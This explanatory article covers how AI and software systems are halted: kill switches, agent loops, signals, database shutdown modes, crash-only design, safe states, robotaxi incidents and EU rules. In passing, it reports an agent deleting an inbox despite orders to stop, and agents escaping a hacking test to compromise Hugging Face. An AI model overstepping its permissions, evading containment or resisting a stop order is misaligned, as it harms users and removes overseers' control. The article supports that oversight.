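# Emergency shutdown of AI and software systems: graceful and immediate halts

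## What is running when an AI service runs

An emergency shutdown is the deliberate stopping of a running system because someone believes it is doing harm or is about to. Refineries, chemical plants and railways have long had equipment for this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, cites an 1893 American statute that required railroads to fit brakes with which the engineer could control a train's speed. Software companies stop systems all the time, mostly for routine reasons such as updates. Since at least 2024, legislators have wanted AI companies to be able to stop their systems in a crisis. A California bill vetoed that September, which Perez also cites, would have required the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", and the European Union's AI Act of the same year calls for a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems.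 The usual phrase in the American proposals of 2026 is "kill switch".

A kill switch is any mechanism, from a software setting to a power breaker, that lets someone stop a running system quickly. A large AI service has many. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, places them at levels from the hardware up to the network connections. A switch may disconnect a single chip or an entire data center, and the person who can throw it may work for a different company from the one that built the AI.

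Some shutdown switches let the system finish its work and clean up, and others stop it immediately. Which kind makes sense depends on what the system is doing at the time, so it helps to know its parts.

### One request

Most people use a large language model as a hosted service. The model runs on a provider's machines, and the user has only a client, which may be a web page, an app, or another company's program. A gateway accepts the client's requests and a load balancer distributes them, according to *AI — LLM Inference Service*, notes on running such a service from the German research laboratory GSI. Behind the gateway and load balancer, an inference server does the computing and a repository stores the model's files.

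Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, traces a single request through vLLM, a widely used inference server. Somewhat simplified, it goes like this:

1. The client sends its text to a front-end server, which gives the request an identifier and converts the text into tokens, the word fragments on which a language model operates.
2. The load balancer picks one of several running copies of the model. For each copy it multiplies the number of waiting requests by four, adds the number already running, and sends the new request to the copy with the lowest score.
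3. The chosen copy puts the request in a waiting queue. When there is memory to spare, a scheduler moves it to the running queue.
4. The model works in steps. In each step the server passes a whole batch of requests through the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and usually gets one new token for each request.
5. The server streams the tokens back to the client as they appear. When the model produces an end marker, or the reply reaches its length limit, the server frees the memory and the request is over.

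At any moment, a busy server holds many half-finished replies. Engineers call this in-flight work, which covers requests, transactions and agent tasks that have started but not finished. Queued requests count too, since clients have already sent them and expect an answer.

A running AI service keeps the model's weights and a cache for each conversation in the chip's memory, and loses both from the chip when the power goes off. Red Hat's *How AI inference works clearly explained* uses the example of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. The model fits on one 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip and leaves roughly 15 to 20 gigabytes free for the caches, which save the server from reprocessing the whole conversation for every token. A typical chat turn takes about 75 megabytes of cache, and a conversation at the model's maximum length takes about 4.8 gigabytes. The server can reload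 the weights from files in storage. A cache usually has no second copy, so the server can rebuild it only if something outside the server kept the text of the conversation.

An interrupted reply hardly matters in a plain chat, where the user sees it break off mid-sentence and asks again. The smallest kill switch in the system interrupts a single reply this way: vLLM's front end can send an abort message that ends one request without affecting the others. Shutting down the entire server has wider effects because of its downstream dependents, meaning every person, program or organisation whose work relies on the system. For example, a company's billing software might call the model a thousand times an hour and may not be able to handle half a reply.

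### One agent task

The steps described so far change nothing outside the service, but an agent can make such changes. An agent is a model that an ordinary program runs in a loop to carry out a task over many steps. This program, called the agent program below, gives the model a list of tools, for example for sending an email or running a command, and carries out the model's tool calls.

Suppose a company has an agent that corrects customer records. The agent program sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model returns a short piece of structured text with the tool name "update record" and the customer's new address. The agent program reads this text, logs in to the customer database with a stored credential (a password or digital key), and changes the row. It then sends the result back to the model, which produces either another tool call or a final answer. Anthropic's guide to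 this loop, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

A model's output is text until a program executes it. In Perez's example, a model that "sends" an email has only output a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the account acts on that request. That program is conventional software. An operator can kill its process, revoke its credential, close its account or cut its connection without the model's cooperation.

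An accident in February 2026 showed the difference. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running an agent program called OpenClaw on a Mac Mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, Yue told it to look through an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and take no action until told to. It began emptying the inbox. Yue typed an order to stop, then another in different words, but the deletions continued until Yue ran to the Mac Mini and killed the processes. The OECD incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

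A typed "stop" is another input to the model. It works if the model's next output contains no tool call, which is usually the case and is presumably why people rely on it. Killing the process stops the program that turns the model's output into actions.

The first complication is that the tools may run on a different machine from the agent program. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and one customer request can trigger several searches before any reply comes back. A customer who kills the agent program on a laptop has no direct control over the tools running on those servers.

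The agent program may also be replaceable by design. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that separates the loop that calls the model from the sandbox (the closed-off environment where the model's code runs) and from the log of past events. Because the log is stored outside the loop, if the loop crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. Killing the process therefore may not end the task unless whatever starts the replacements is also told to stop. The same design keeps credentials for custom tools in a separate vault, which the loop reaches only through a go-between, so there is a second place to stop the agent if the first one fails.

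Operators also need to know which program to stop. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and reached the open internet, where about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The incident is consistent with the principle, since every step of the break-in was still a program executing a model's output. But a program that may run arbitrary commands can start further programs on other people's machines, and whoever can stop the first program can't necessarily stop the others. Conventional controls are enough when somebody knows which programs are acting on the output and has control of them, but the principle is not much help when nobody does.

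### A training job

Training, the computation that produces the weights, is a single calculation spread over thousands of chips, with no queue of customer requests. Each chip holds a slice of the model and of the optimizer state, the running record used to calculate how to adjust each weight. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a paper on finding faults in training jobs, cites Meta's figure of 32,000 chips for its Llama 4 Behemoth model and notes that a full run can occupy a cluster for months. In every round the chips exchange results and wait for one another, so if one stalls, the rest sit idle.

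A training job's progress is held in the chips' memory, where it is easily lost, so engineers save a checkpoint at intervals. A checkpoint is a copy of the model, the optimizer state and anything else the job needs to resume. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that a job on 100,000 chips has a failure about every 18 minutes. In the usual arrangement, each failure sends every chip back to the last checkpoint, and recovery takes up to 10 minutes. When it takes the full 10, only 8 of every 18 minutes are useful, or 44 percent.

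A large training job goes through something close to an emergency halt several times an hour, and recovers. A deliberate halt loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart. At this scale that is expensive, but it does little other harm, because a job that only reads text and adjusts weights has few ways to leave problems in the outside world when it stops.

Salpekar and colleagues propose dividing the chips into groups of several thousand, each of which trains its own copy of the model and regularly pools results with the rest. When a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others keep training. In tests with 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80 percent. It also means that shutting down a few thousand chips only slows the job, where once it would have stopped it entirely.

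### The systems that do the restarting

When a process dies or chips go missing, the control plane detects the failure and brings up replacements. The control plane consists of the systems that start, configure and stop other systems, while the data plane consists of the systems that serve users. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives the example of renting a virtual server. The control plane finds a physical machine with room, attaches storage and a network connection, and issues credentials. Once the server is running, it belongs to the data plane.

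Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines, divides the work in a similar way. Its control plane stores data about the cluster centrally and assigns programs to machines. A small program on each machine keeps the assigned programs running. An operator who kills one of those programs by hand may well find a new copy running moments later. To keep it stopped, the operator has to change the instructions in the control plane.

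Attacking the control plane does not stop the service either. AWS's *Static stability* explains how Amazon designs its services so that the data plane keeps its existing state and continues running when the control plane fails. Customers want this during an accident, but in an emergency a broken control plane leaves the service running and removes the normal means of stopping it.

### What "off" can mean

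An order to "turn off" an AI service can therefore mean several things. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require large AI companies to maintain a shutdown capability, lists four actions: stopping inference (running the model to produce output), ending user access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the technology down. The bill does not define "shut down". It would also require a company under such an order to preserve the model's weights, so the model would still exist after even the most complete shutdown.

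One real case fell somewhere in the middle of that list. In mid-June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez writes that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Customers could no longer use the models, but Anthropic still had them. It trained a new safeguard and put Fable 5 back into worldwide service on July 1.

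That was a halt in which the owner controlled every copy. OpenAI cannot switch off gpt-oss-120b on a stranger's computer. Even when a system has a single owner, ending its process does not stop everything it started or undo what it did. Perez points to tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, which somebody has to close one by one. An agent may have handed part of its job to other agents, which keep working. A job may be queued on another company's machine to run at a set time. If the system put a wrong address in a customer record, the error remains, and other software may already have printed it on a label.

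*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the off switch as a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, but notes that the argument for it assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, that the activity is in components they can reach, and that interrupting it creates no greater hazard. These assumptions nearly always hold for a chat reply, but each needs checking for an agent that has a company's credentials and has been running for a day before anyone tries to stop it.

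Whoever orders a halt therefore decides, deliberately or by default, how much more the system may do and what condition everything is left in.

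## Graceful and immediate halts defined

A graceful halt gives a system time to finish or save its work after the order to stop, while an immediate halt gives it no time to do anything further. Most real mechanisms fall between the two. They differ in whether the system still accepts new work, what happens to in-flight work, whether any clean-up code runs (for example, to close files or write a last record), and when the process ends or loses power.

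| Kind of halt | New work | In-flight work | Clean-up | Process or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful, no time limit | None accepted | Runs to its end, however long that takes | Complete | Ends after the last piece of work |
| Graceful, cancelling work | None accepted | Stops early; the system undoes it or records how far it got | Complete | Ends after clean-up |
| Graceful, with a time limit | None accepted | Finishes if it can do so in time | Complete if time allows | Ends at the limit at the latest |
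| Immediate | None accepted | Breaks off wherever it is | None | Ends at once |

How soon a graceful halt stops a system depends on what counts as a piece of work. Suppose an agent is correcting a thousand customer records and has reached number 400. If the whole task is one piece of work, a graceful halt with no time limit lets the agent correct the other 600, which is bad if someone ordered the halt because the corrections were wrong. If each record is a separate piece, the agent finishes number 400 and stops. An immediate halt might stop the agent after it has changed the record but before it has logged the change.

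### How machine builders define a stop

Factory machinery has standard definitions for all this. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sets out three stop categories, which appear in the British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2018):

- **Category 0:** the machine's actuators (the motors, solenoids and cylinders that move it) lose power immediately. The standard's term for this is an uncontrolled stop.
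- **Category 1:** the controls use power to bring the machine to a stop, and then remove the power.
- **Category 2:** the controls bring the machine to a stop, and the power stays on.

A category 1 stop can be faster than a category 0 stop. Under category 0, a heavy wheel loses power and may coast for a while, whereas under category 1 the motor can brake it.

The categories concern power to the moving parts, and the controller may stay on throughout. According to a note in the standard, it can be enough to remove whatever produces the force, for instance by disengaging a clutch. For an AI agent, the rough equivalent is to revoke its credentials and leave the model running.

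An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, according to *Emergency stop considerations*, a guide by the motor maker JVL that quotes an earlier edition of the standard. Category 2 is therefore for ordinary operation.

A companion standard, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), covers the emergency stop. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must override every other function of the machine in every operating mode. It must not interfere with other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop holds until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine.

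ISO also requires designers to build the stop so that the person pressing the button doesn't have to consider what will happen next. The designer has to consider that beforehand, which may lead to a fixed shutdown sequence or a particular rate of braking. By this measure many software kill switches aren't emergency stops, because the operator first has to work out, for example, whether stopping will damage the database.

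### SIGTERM and SIGKILL

Linux and other Unix-like operating systems stop a program by sending its process a signal, a numbered message delivered by the kernel (the core of the operating system). The two most relevant signals here are SIGTERM and SIGKILL.

SIGTERM is a request to end a process, and the program's author can write a handler, a function that runs when the signal arrives. According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)* page, the kernel checks for waiting signals before it returns control to the program, and if one has a handler, it runs the handler first. The handler might save the program's state, delete temporary files and then end the process. The program can also block or ignore SIGTERM, as the GNU C Library manual explains, and carry on as before. If the author wrote no handler, the default applies and the process ends. The same SIGTERM can therefore produce a graceful halt,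 an abrupt one or none at all, depending on code that the person sending it may never have seen.

A process cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, and the kernel ends the process without running any more of its code. The GNU manual recommends using it only after milder methods have failed. According to the manual, a process that survives SIGKILL is evidence of a bug in the operating system.

In an emergency, the important difference is that SIGTERM works only if the target program is still behaving properly, while SIGKILL needs only a working kernel. SIGTERM may fail if the program has hung, or if someone has altered its handler, which an agent with permission to edit its own program could also do.

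SIGKILL resembles a category 0 stop, and SIGTERM resembles the controlled part of a category 1 stop. An inference server that finishes its requests and then waits with the model still loaded is closer to category 2. The comparison fails when the software is driving a machine, because if an operator kills the controlling process, the motors may keep power and continue following the last command they received.

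Most Linux systems use a program called systemd to start and stop services. By default, stopping a service stops all of its processes, including any that the main process started. An administrator can configure systemd to kill only the main process, but the Linux manual's *systemd.kill(5)* page advises against this because the other processes can keep running while systemd lists the service as stopped.

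### Three ways to stop a database

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has three shutdown modes, and its documentation is unusually exact about each. The descriptions here follow two pages of that documentation, *Shutting Down the Server* and *pg_ctl*, the manual page for PostgreSQL's control program.

In "smart" mode, the server refuses new connections but lets existing sessions continue normally, and it shuts down once the last one ends. The database then needs no repair when it next starts. However, the wait has no limit. EnterpriseDB's *PostgreSQL Shutdown* (2015) says it could last "a very long time, perhaps forever". During that time new clients can't connect, and a connected program that is doing damage can continue until it disconnects.

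In "fast" mode the server also refuses new connections, but it cancels every open transaction (a group of changes that takes effect all together or not at all), disconnects the clients and exits. The next start again needs no repair, but clients have to redo the cancelled work. Fast mode replaced smart mode as the default in PostgreSQL 9.5.

Even fast mode can be slow, because the server has to bring its files on disk up to date before it exits. In *PostgreSQL shutdown modes*, on the pgsql-hackers developers' mailing list, a contributor complained that this was in some ways worse for users than smart mode, because the server has already disconnected everyone and they can't reconnect until it finishes. The contributor suggested doing most of the writing while users are still connected, to shorten the shutdown itself. That works for planned maintenance, but in an emergency it adds time before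 the harmful sessions end.

In PostgreSQL's "immediate" shutdown mode, the supervising process signals all the others to quit immediately and sends SIGKILL to any that remain after five seconds. The server skips its normal shutdown work, so when it next starts, it has to repair the data files by replaying the write-ahead log, where it records each change before touching the files. The PostgreSQL documentation recommends this mode only in emergencies.

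Suppose the agent correcting customer records saves each correction as its own transaction. Smart mode lets it continue until its session ends. Fast and immediate modes both discard the correction in progress and keep the 399 already committed. They differ mainly in how long the next start takes.

Although the database can recover from a crash, its developers advise against sending SIGKILL to the supervising process. The signal kills the process before it can release shared memory or tell the other processes to stop, so an administrator might have to stop them by hand.

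### Most designs combine the two

The usual arrangement is a graceful halt with a deadline. *Reliability and resources*, a lesson on running Linux services, describes how systemd by default sends SIGTERM, waits 90 seconds and then sends SIGKILL to any remaining processes. The wait is a grace period, the fixed time between the order to stop and the forced end. Container systems such as Kubernetes follow a similar sequence, and even PostgreSQL's immediate mode has a five-second grace period.

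This arrangement suits routine stops well because a healthy program has time to clean up, and systemd can end a broken one from outside, without its cooperation. It is also stricter than a category 1 stop as the standard words it. In a category 1 stop, the power goes off once the machine has come to rest, while systemd kills the process at the deadline whether or not it has finished.

The drawback of a graceful halt is that the system can keep acting during the grace period. An agent that makes one tool call a second and doesn't stop its loop on SIGTERM can make another 90 calls before systemd kills it.

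Combining the two steps also requires both programs to use the signals in the same way. PostgreSQL's supervising process responds to SIGTERM with a smart shutdown. If an administrator has set systemd to send SIGTERM to the main process alone, a single client that stays connected can hold up the shutdown for the full 90 seconds. systemd then sends SIGKILL, which PostgreSQL's developers advise against using to stop the database. An administrator can avoid this by having systemd send SIGINT, which starts a fast shutdown.

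A time limit in a shutdown tool may restrict only how long the tool waits, in which case it isn't a grace period. PostgreSQL's control program, for example, waits 60 seconds by default and then reports failure, but the shutdown may continue in the background and eventually succeed.

### Measures that are not halts

Several other measures reduce or interrupt what a system does without ending it. In an emergency, people may use one of them when they want a halt, or the reverse.

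Throttling limits how fast a system works. An agent restricted to one email a minute does less damage per hour, but it keeps sending emails.

Pausing freezes a system so that it can later continue from the same point. On Linux, the SIGSTOP signal pauses a process and SIGCONT resumes it. A process can't refuse SIGSTOP or SIGKILL. A paused process loses no work, and investigators can examine its memory. But it also keeps its database locks, so other programs may have to wait for it, and when it resumes, it may go straight on to the next deletion. An operator can resume a process by accident. According to the Linux manual, when systemd stops a service, it sends SIGCONT right after SIGTERM so that even a frozen process can clean up. An operator who freezes a misbehaving agent and then uses the ordinary stop command therefore resumes it and gives it a grace period. SIGKILL would end the agent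 without resuming it or giving it a grace period.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. A database rolls back a transaction by discarding its unfinished changes, as it does during a fast shutdown. A company rolls back a software release by putting the previous version back into service, and users may notice no interruption. Neither kind of rollback can recall an email that has already been sent.

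A fallback is a substitute, such as an older model or a manual procedure, that takes over when a system stops. It can also take over only part of the work. Perez recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while Fable 5 answered the rest.

### The case against a separate clean shutdown

If a system has to survive crashes anyway, it isn't obvious why anyone should build a graceful halt at all. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, argued that for internet services nobody should. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

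1. Nobody can build a system that is certain never to crash. That includes telephone switches and mainframes.
2. Software therefore has to be at least as well prepared for a crash as for a clean shutdown.
3. Once software can crash safely, a separate way of shutting it down needs some further justification. The frequent one is faster normal operation.
4. The separate way has a cost. It means more code and more ways of changing stored data, and so more room for bugs.
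5. Recovery code has to work flawlessly, but it seldom runs and is hard to test. If every start is a recovery, that code gets exercised every time.

They concluded that a system should have one way to stop, which is to crash, and one way to start, which is to recover.

Candea and Fox complain that recovery code goes untested. The fifth premise is easy to misremember as the same complaint about clean-shutdown code. The complaint fits recovery code better, because a company that updates its software every week runs its clean shutdown every week but may not run its crash recovery for a year. Those weekly shutdowns don't test whether the clean shutdown works when the system is overloaded or half broken, which is when it would be needed in an emergency.

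"Crash-Only Software" (2003) illustrates the trade of safety for speed with a file system that holds some updates in memory because writing to disk is slow. It runs faster, but a crash leaves the disk inconsistent, and the repair is long and sometimes impossible. The paper also reports what it calls a casual comparison of restart times. Red Hat Linux took 104 seconds to restart after a clean shutdown and 75 after a crash. Windows XP took 61 and 48, and the JBoss application server took 47 and 39. No important data was lost. Three systems are thin evidence, and computers have changed a great deal since 2003, but the figures show that a graceful halt can add time to both the shutdown and the restart.

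A prototype that restarted small components individually completed 78 percent more client requests under deliberately introduced faults than a version without such restarts. This result supports fast partial recovery, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having no clean shutdown.

The first premise holds at least as well for machines as for software, since the power can always fail. The second also holds, but being prepared means something different. A database is prepared for a crash if it can restore its data when it restarts. Restarting a machine can't undo an injury, so the machine has to be safe during the crash itself, for instance with brakes that engage when the power fails.

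The third premise is false for many machines. Their builders provide a controlled stop mainly because cutting the power can be dangerous, not to speed up normal operation. ISO notes that some equipment, such as magnetic chucks, may have to keep running through an emergency stop. A magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place while a machine works on it, and if the magnet loses power while the piece is spinning, the piece may come loose. Perez points out that an escalator that stops abruptly can injure its riders. The extra code described in the fourth premise is still a drawback in these cases, but the added safety may be well worth it. As for the fifth premise, rehearsing recovery every day by cutting the power to a loaded escalator could injure people.

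Software with outside effects falls somewhere in between. Suppose an agent program sends a payment and crashes before recording it. On restart, its records don't show whether the payment went out. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, it may not pay at all. To deal with this, Candea and Fox label each request as idempotent or not. An idempotent operation has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting a customer's address to a given value is idempotent, so the system can safely repeat it, but sending a payment ordinarily isn't. For operations that aren't idempotent, they suggest rolling back, taking a compensating action (a later step that offsets the first, such as a refund) or living with the inconsistency.

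"Crash-Only Software" limits its design to services that handle many short tasks inside a single data center under one administration, and most requests have to be idempotent for the design to work. An agent that works for a day with accounts at several companies is far outside those limits. Its operator would need some other way to know what it had done before it stopped. A graceful halt is useful here because it gives the agent program a moment to record this.

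These objections don't undermine one part of Candea and Fox's argument, that the off switch should be entirely outside the component. It should run none of the component's code and not rely on the component working correctly. Their examples are SIGKILL and turning off the machine. This is good advice for any AI system that is stopped because of its behavior, even if it also has a graceful halt for routine shutdowns.

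Automatic restarts in a crash-only design can be unsafe after an emergency halt. To keep services available as much as possible, a recovery program restarts a crashed component automatically, and other components resubmit the requests it dropped. One of those requests may be the one that caused the harm. The emergency-stop rule for machinery is safer here because the stop holds until a person resets it, and the reset alone doesn't restart the machine. A crash-only service can meet that rule only if the operator can also switch off the automatic restarts and retries.

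## The safe state: when stopping is itself dangerous

A system is in a safe state when it and everything it affects can be left as they are without further harm. A system can stop without reaching a safe state. A car that stalls on a railway crossing has stopped, but a train could still hit it. A refrigerator full of vaccines is in a safe state only while it runs, because the vaccines can spoil if they get warm.

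A kill switch guarantees at most that the system stops. Whether stopping is safe depends on what the system was controlling, carrying or blocking at that moment, and on whether anything else takes over.

### Fail-safe, fail-silent and fail-operational

Engineers have long had to decide what a machine should do when part of it breaks. Their answers also apply to deliberate halts, because the rest of the system often can't distinguish a part that someone switched off from one that failed.

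In a fail-safe design, a fault moves the system into its safe state. A fuel valve may have a spring that pushes it shut and a powered actuator that holds it open, so losing power stops the fuel. Perez describes this as the dominant practice for automatic shutdown systems in process plants, although the international standard does not require it.

A fail-silent component produces either correct output or none. For example, a car's electronic brake controller may have two processors that do the same calculation and compare answers. If the answers differ, the controller disconnects itself so that it can't send a wrong command. This is safe only if the car can brake without it, for instance because the pedal still works the brakes hydraulically.

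A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault because it cannot stop safely in time. A modern airliner's safe state is on the ground, which may be hours away, so the plane has several flight-control computers. If one fails, the others keep the plane under control.

An immediate halt suits a fail-safe system, but it would be disastrous for an airliner if it stopped all the computers at once. Most AI services are closest to fail-silent systems. After an immediate halt they stop producing output, and the people and programs that relied on it have to manage without it.

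### Why a chemical plant has to come down in order

Some industrial processes are dangerous to interrupt because the running equipment keeps them under control. Perez explains that a chemical plant controls heat, pressure and reactive material while it operates, and that an abrupt halt may release them all at once. This can cause a runaway reaction or a cloud of toxic gas.

Suppose a reactor vessel contains chemicals that give off heat as they react, and pumps circulate cooling water around it. If someone cuts all the power, no new chemicals enter, but those already in the vessel keep reacting without cooling. The mixture heats up, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat. A safer sequence is to stop the feed first, keep the cooling running until the reaction has died down, release the remaining pressure through equipment built for it, and only then switch off the pumps.

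Industrial plants have several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms. If a measurement crosses a set limit, an automatic system of sensors, control logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment are the backup if that system fails. Attackers can also target the automatic system. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

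American workplace safety law allows for shutdowns that have to be done in sequence. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close a plant, but the Secretary of Labor can ask a district court to bar people from the dangerous area. The court's order may not exclude people needed to shut operations down "in a safe and orderly manner", even though they may be in danger while they do it.

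Federal rules also assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", who may not be the first to notice a problem. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

### When the graceful maneuver did the harm

The chemical plant is a strong argument for graceful halts, but a controlled sequence can also injure someone. On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi ran her over, detected a person and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

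Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions. It clears the lane, makes a second crash less likely and lets passengers get out at the curb. It is like a program finishing its current task and closing its files before it exits. In this case the car had already stopped, and pulling over made things much worse.

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarizes the three errors Exponent identified. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. As a result, the car continued when it should have made an emergency stop. The designers had provided for both responses, but the choice between them depended on the software's incorrect model of the crash.

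In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying the defect could make the car try to pull over after some collisions "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise specifically mentioned the case of a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

Fortune reports that in early communications with some regulators, Cruise disclosed only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. The car did stop at first, but then dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise said one reason was the department's claim that the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

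### When staying put did the harm

Staying in place is not always the safe choice for a driverless car in doubt, though the Cruise accident might suggest it is. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo robotaxis stayed where they were. Waymo (2026) explained why in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer, which usually comes quickly. But at about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed, leaving some cars stationary at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or return them to the depot.

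Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the category regulators reserve for cars that can't proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that this count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so it overstates how often the cars themselves blocked traffic. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. That is consistent with the figure of more than 60 that city officials gave at a hearing, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

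A few dozen stopped cars can cause trouble. A city supervisor at the hearing pointed to video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos, and Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of stopped cars could get in rescuers' way during an earthquake or fire.

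Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable safe state for a single car, but it stopped being safe when many cars waited at once for the same remote staff. Perez makes a similar point about railways, where controllers who stop one train must account for the trains behind and around it. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations.

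When a robotaxi stops in traffic, its passengers may have no safe way out even if the doors open. On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at once in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on overpasses. Fortune (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, and a traffic officer said that the doors could open, according to GDN Online. But The Republic reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

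A wait that is harmless at first may become harmful. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymos idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. A safe state that uses power has a time limit. On November 18, Campbell (2026) described in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* several cars that couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

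These stalls mostly delayed people, while the Cruise car nearly killed a woman. Staying still is therefore the better default when a car may have hit someone, but not necessarily when a whole fleet is caught in a blackout.

### What the EU AI Act leaves open

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control. Most chatbots and coding agents are not high-risk unless someone uses them for one of these purposes.

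The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Perez observes that the provision leaves open what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system and when, and who is accountable if nobody does. Official guidance has not answered these questions so far. AESIA (2025), a Spanish guide to human oversight under the Act, restates the requirement as a duty to have a mechanism or procedure to deactivate the system. Its section on the provision does not explain what a safe state is, although one of the guide's running examples is a smart insulin pump, which could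 be dangerous to deactivate.

The wording can be read narrowly, to mean that the system itself comes to an orderly stop, or broadly, to include everything the system affects. The frozen cars in Wuhan might satisfy the narrow reading, but only the broad one would cover their passengers' safety. The phrase also implies that a safe state involves a halt, which is false for a fail-operational system. The overseer of such a system would have to rely on the provision's other power, to intervene without stopping it.

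In the legislators' defense, one sentence had to cover everything from software that screens job applicants to controls for industrial machinery, and any detailed definition would have been wrong for many of these systems. Technical standards are a better place for the detail. But the European Parliament's research service reports that by October 2026 only one of the harmonized standards for high-risk AI had come out, and it concerned quality management. A draft covering human oversight was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025.

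### Four AI systems

A chatbot is the easiest case. If its reply breaks off, the safe state is usually a visible notice that the reply is incomplete. Without one, a partial answer can look complete, as when a reply about a medicine gives the dose but stops before the warning for people with kidney disease. For a user in a crisis, the notice should also include where to find a human being.

**A coding agent halfway through a database migration** is harder. A migration changes how a database is organized. Suppose a company stores each customer's address in one column and wants separate columns for street, city and postcode. The agent might proceed as follows:

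1. Add the new columns, which are empty.
2. Copy each address into them, piece by piece.
3. Switch the company's application over to the new columns.
4. Delete the old column.

A halt after step 1 does no harm. A halt during step 2 is tolerable because the application still uses the old column, although any copied address goes out of date if the customer moves in the meantime. A halt during step 3 is dangerous. If only half the company's servers have switched, they save new addresses in different places, and the records keep diverging until all the servers use the same column. After step 4, restoring a backup may be the only way to undo the change.

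Transactions help with part of this. PostgreSQL can include most structural changes in a transaction, so an immediate halt discards them all, while MySQL generally commits each one as it happens. Neither database can undo step 3, because it happens on other machines. The agent's safe states are therefore the points between steps, and if it is halted during step 3, somebody has to finish the switch or reverse it.

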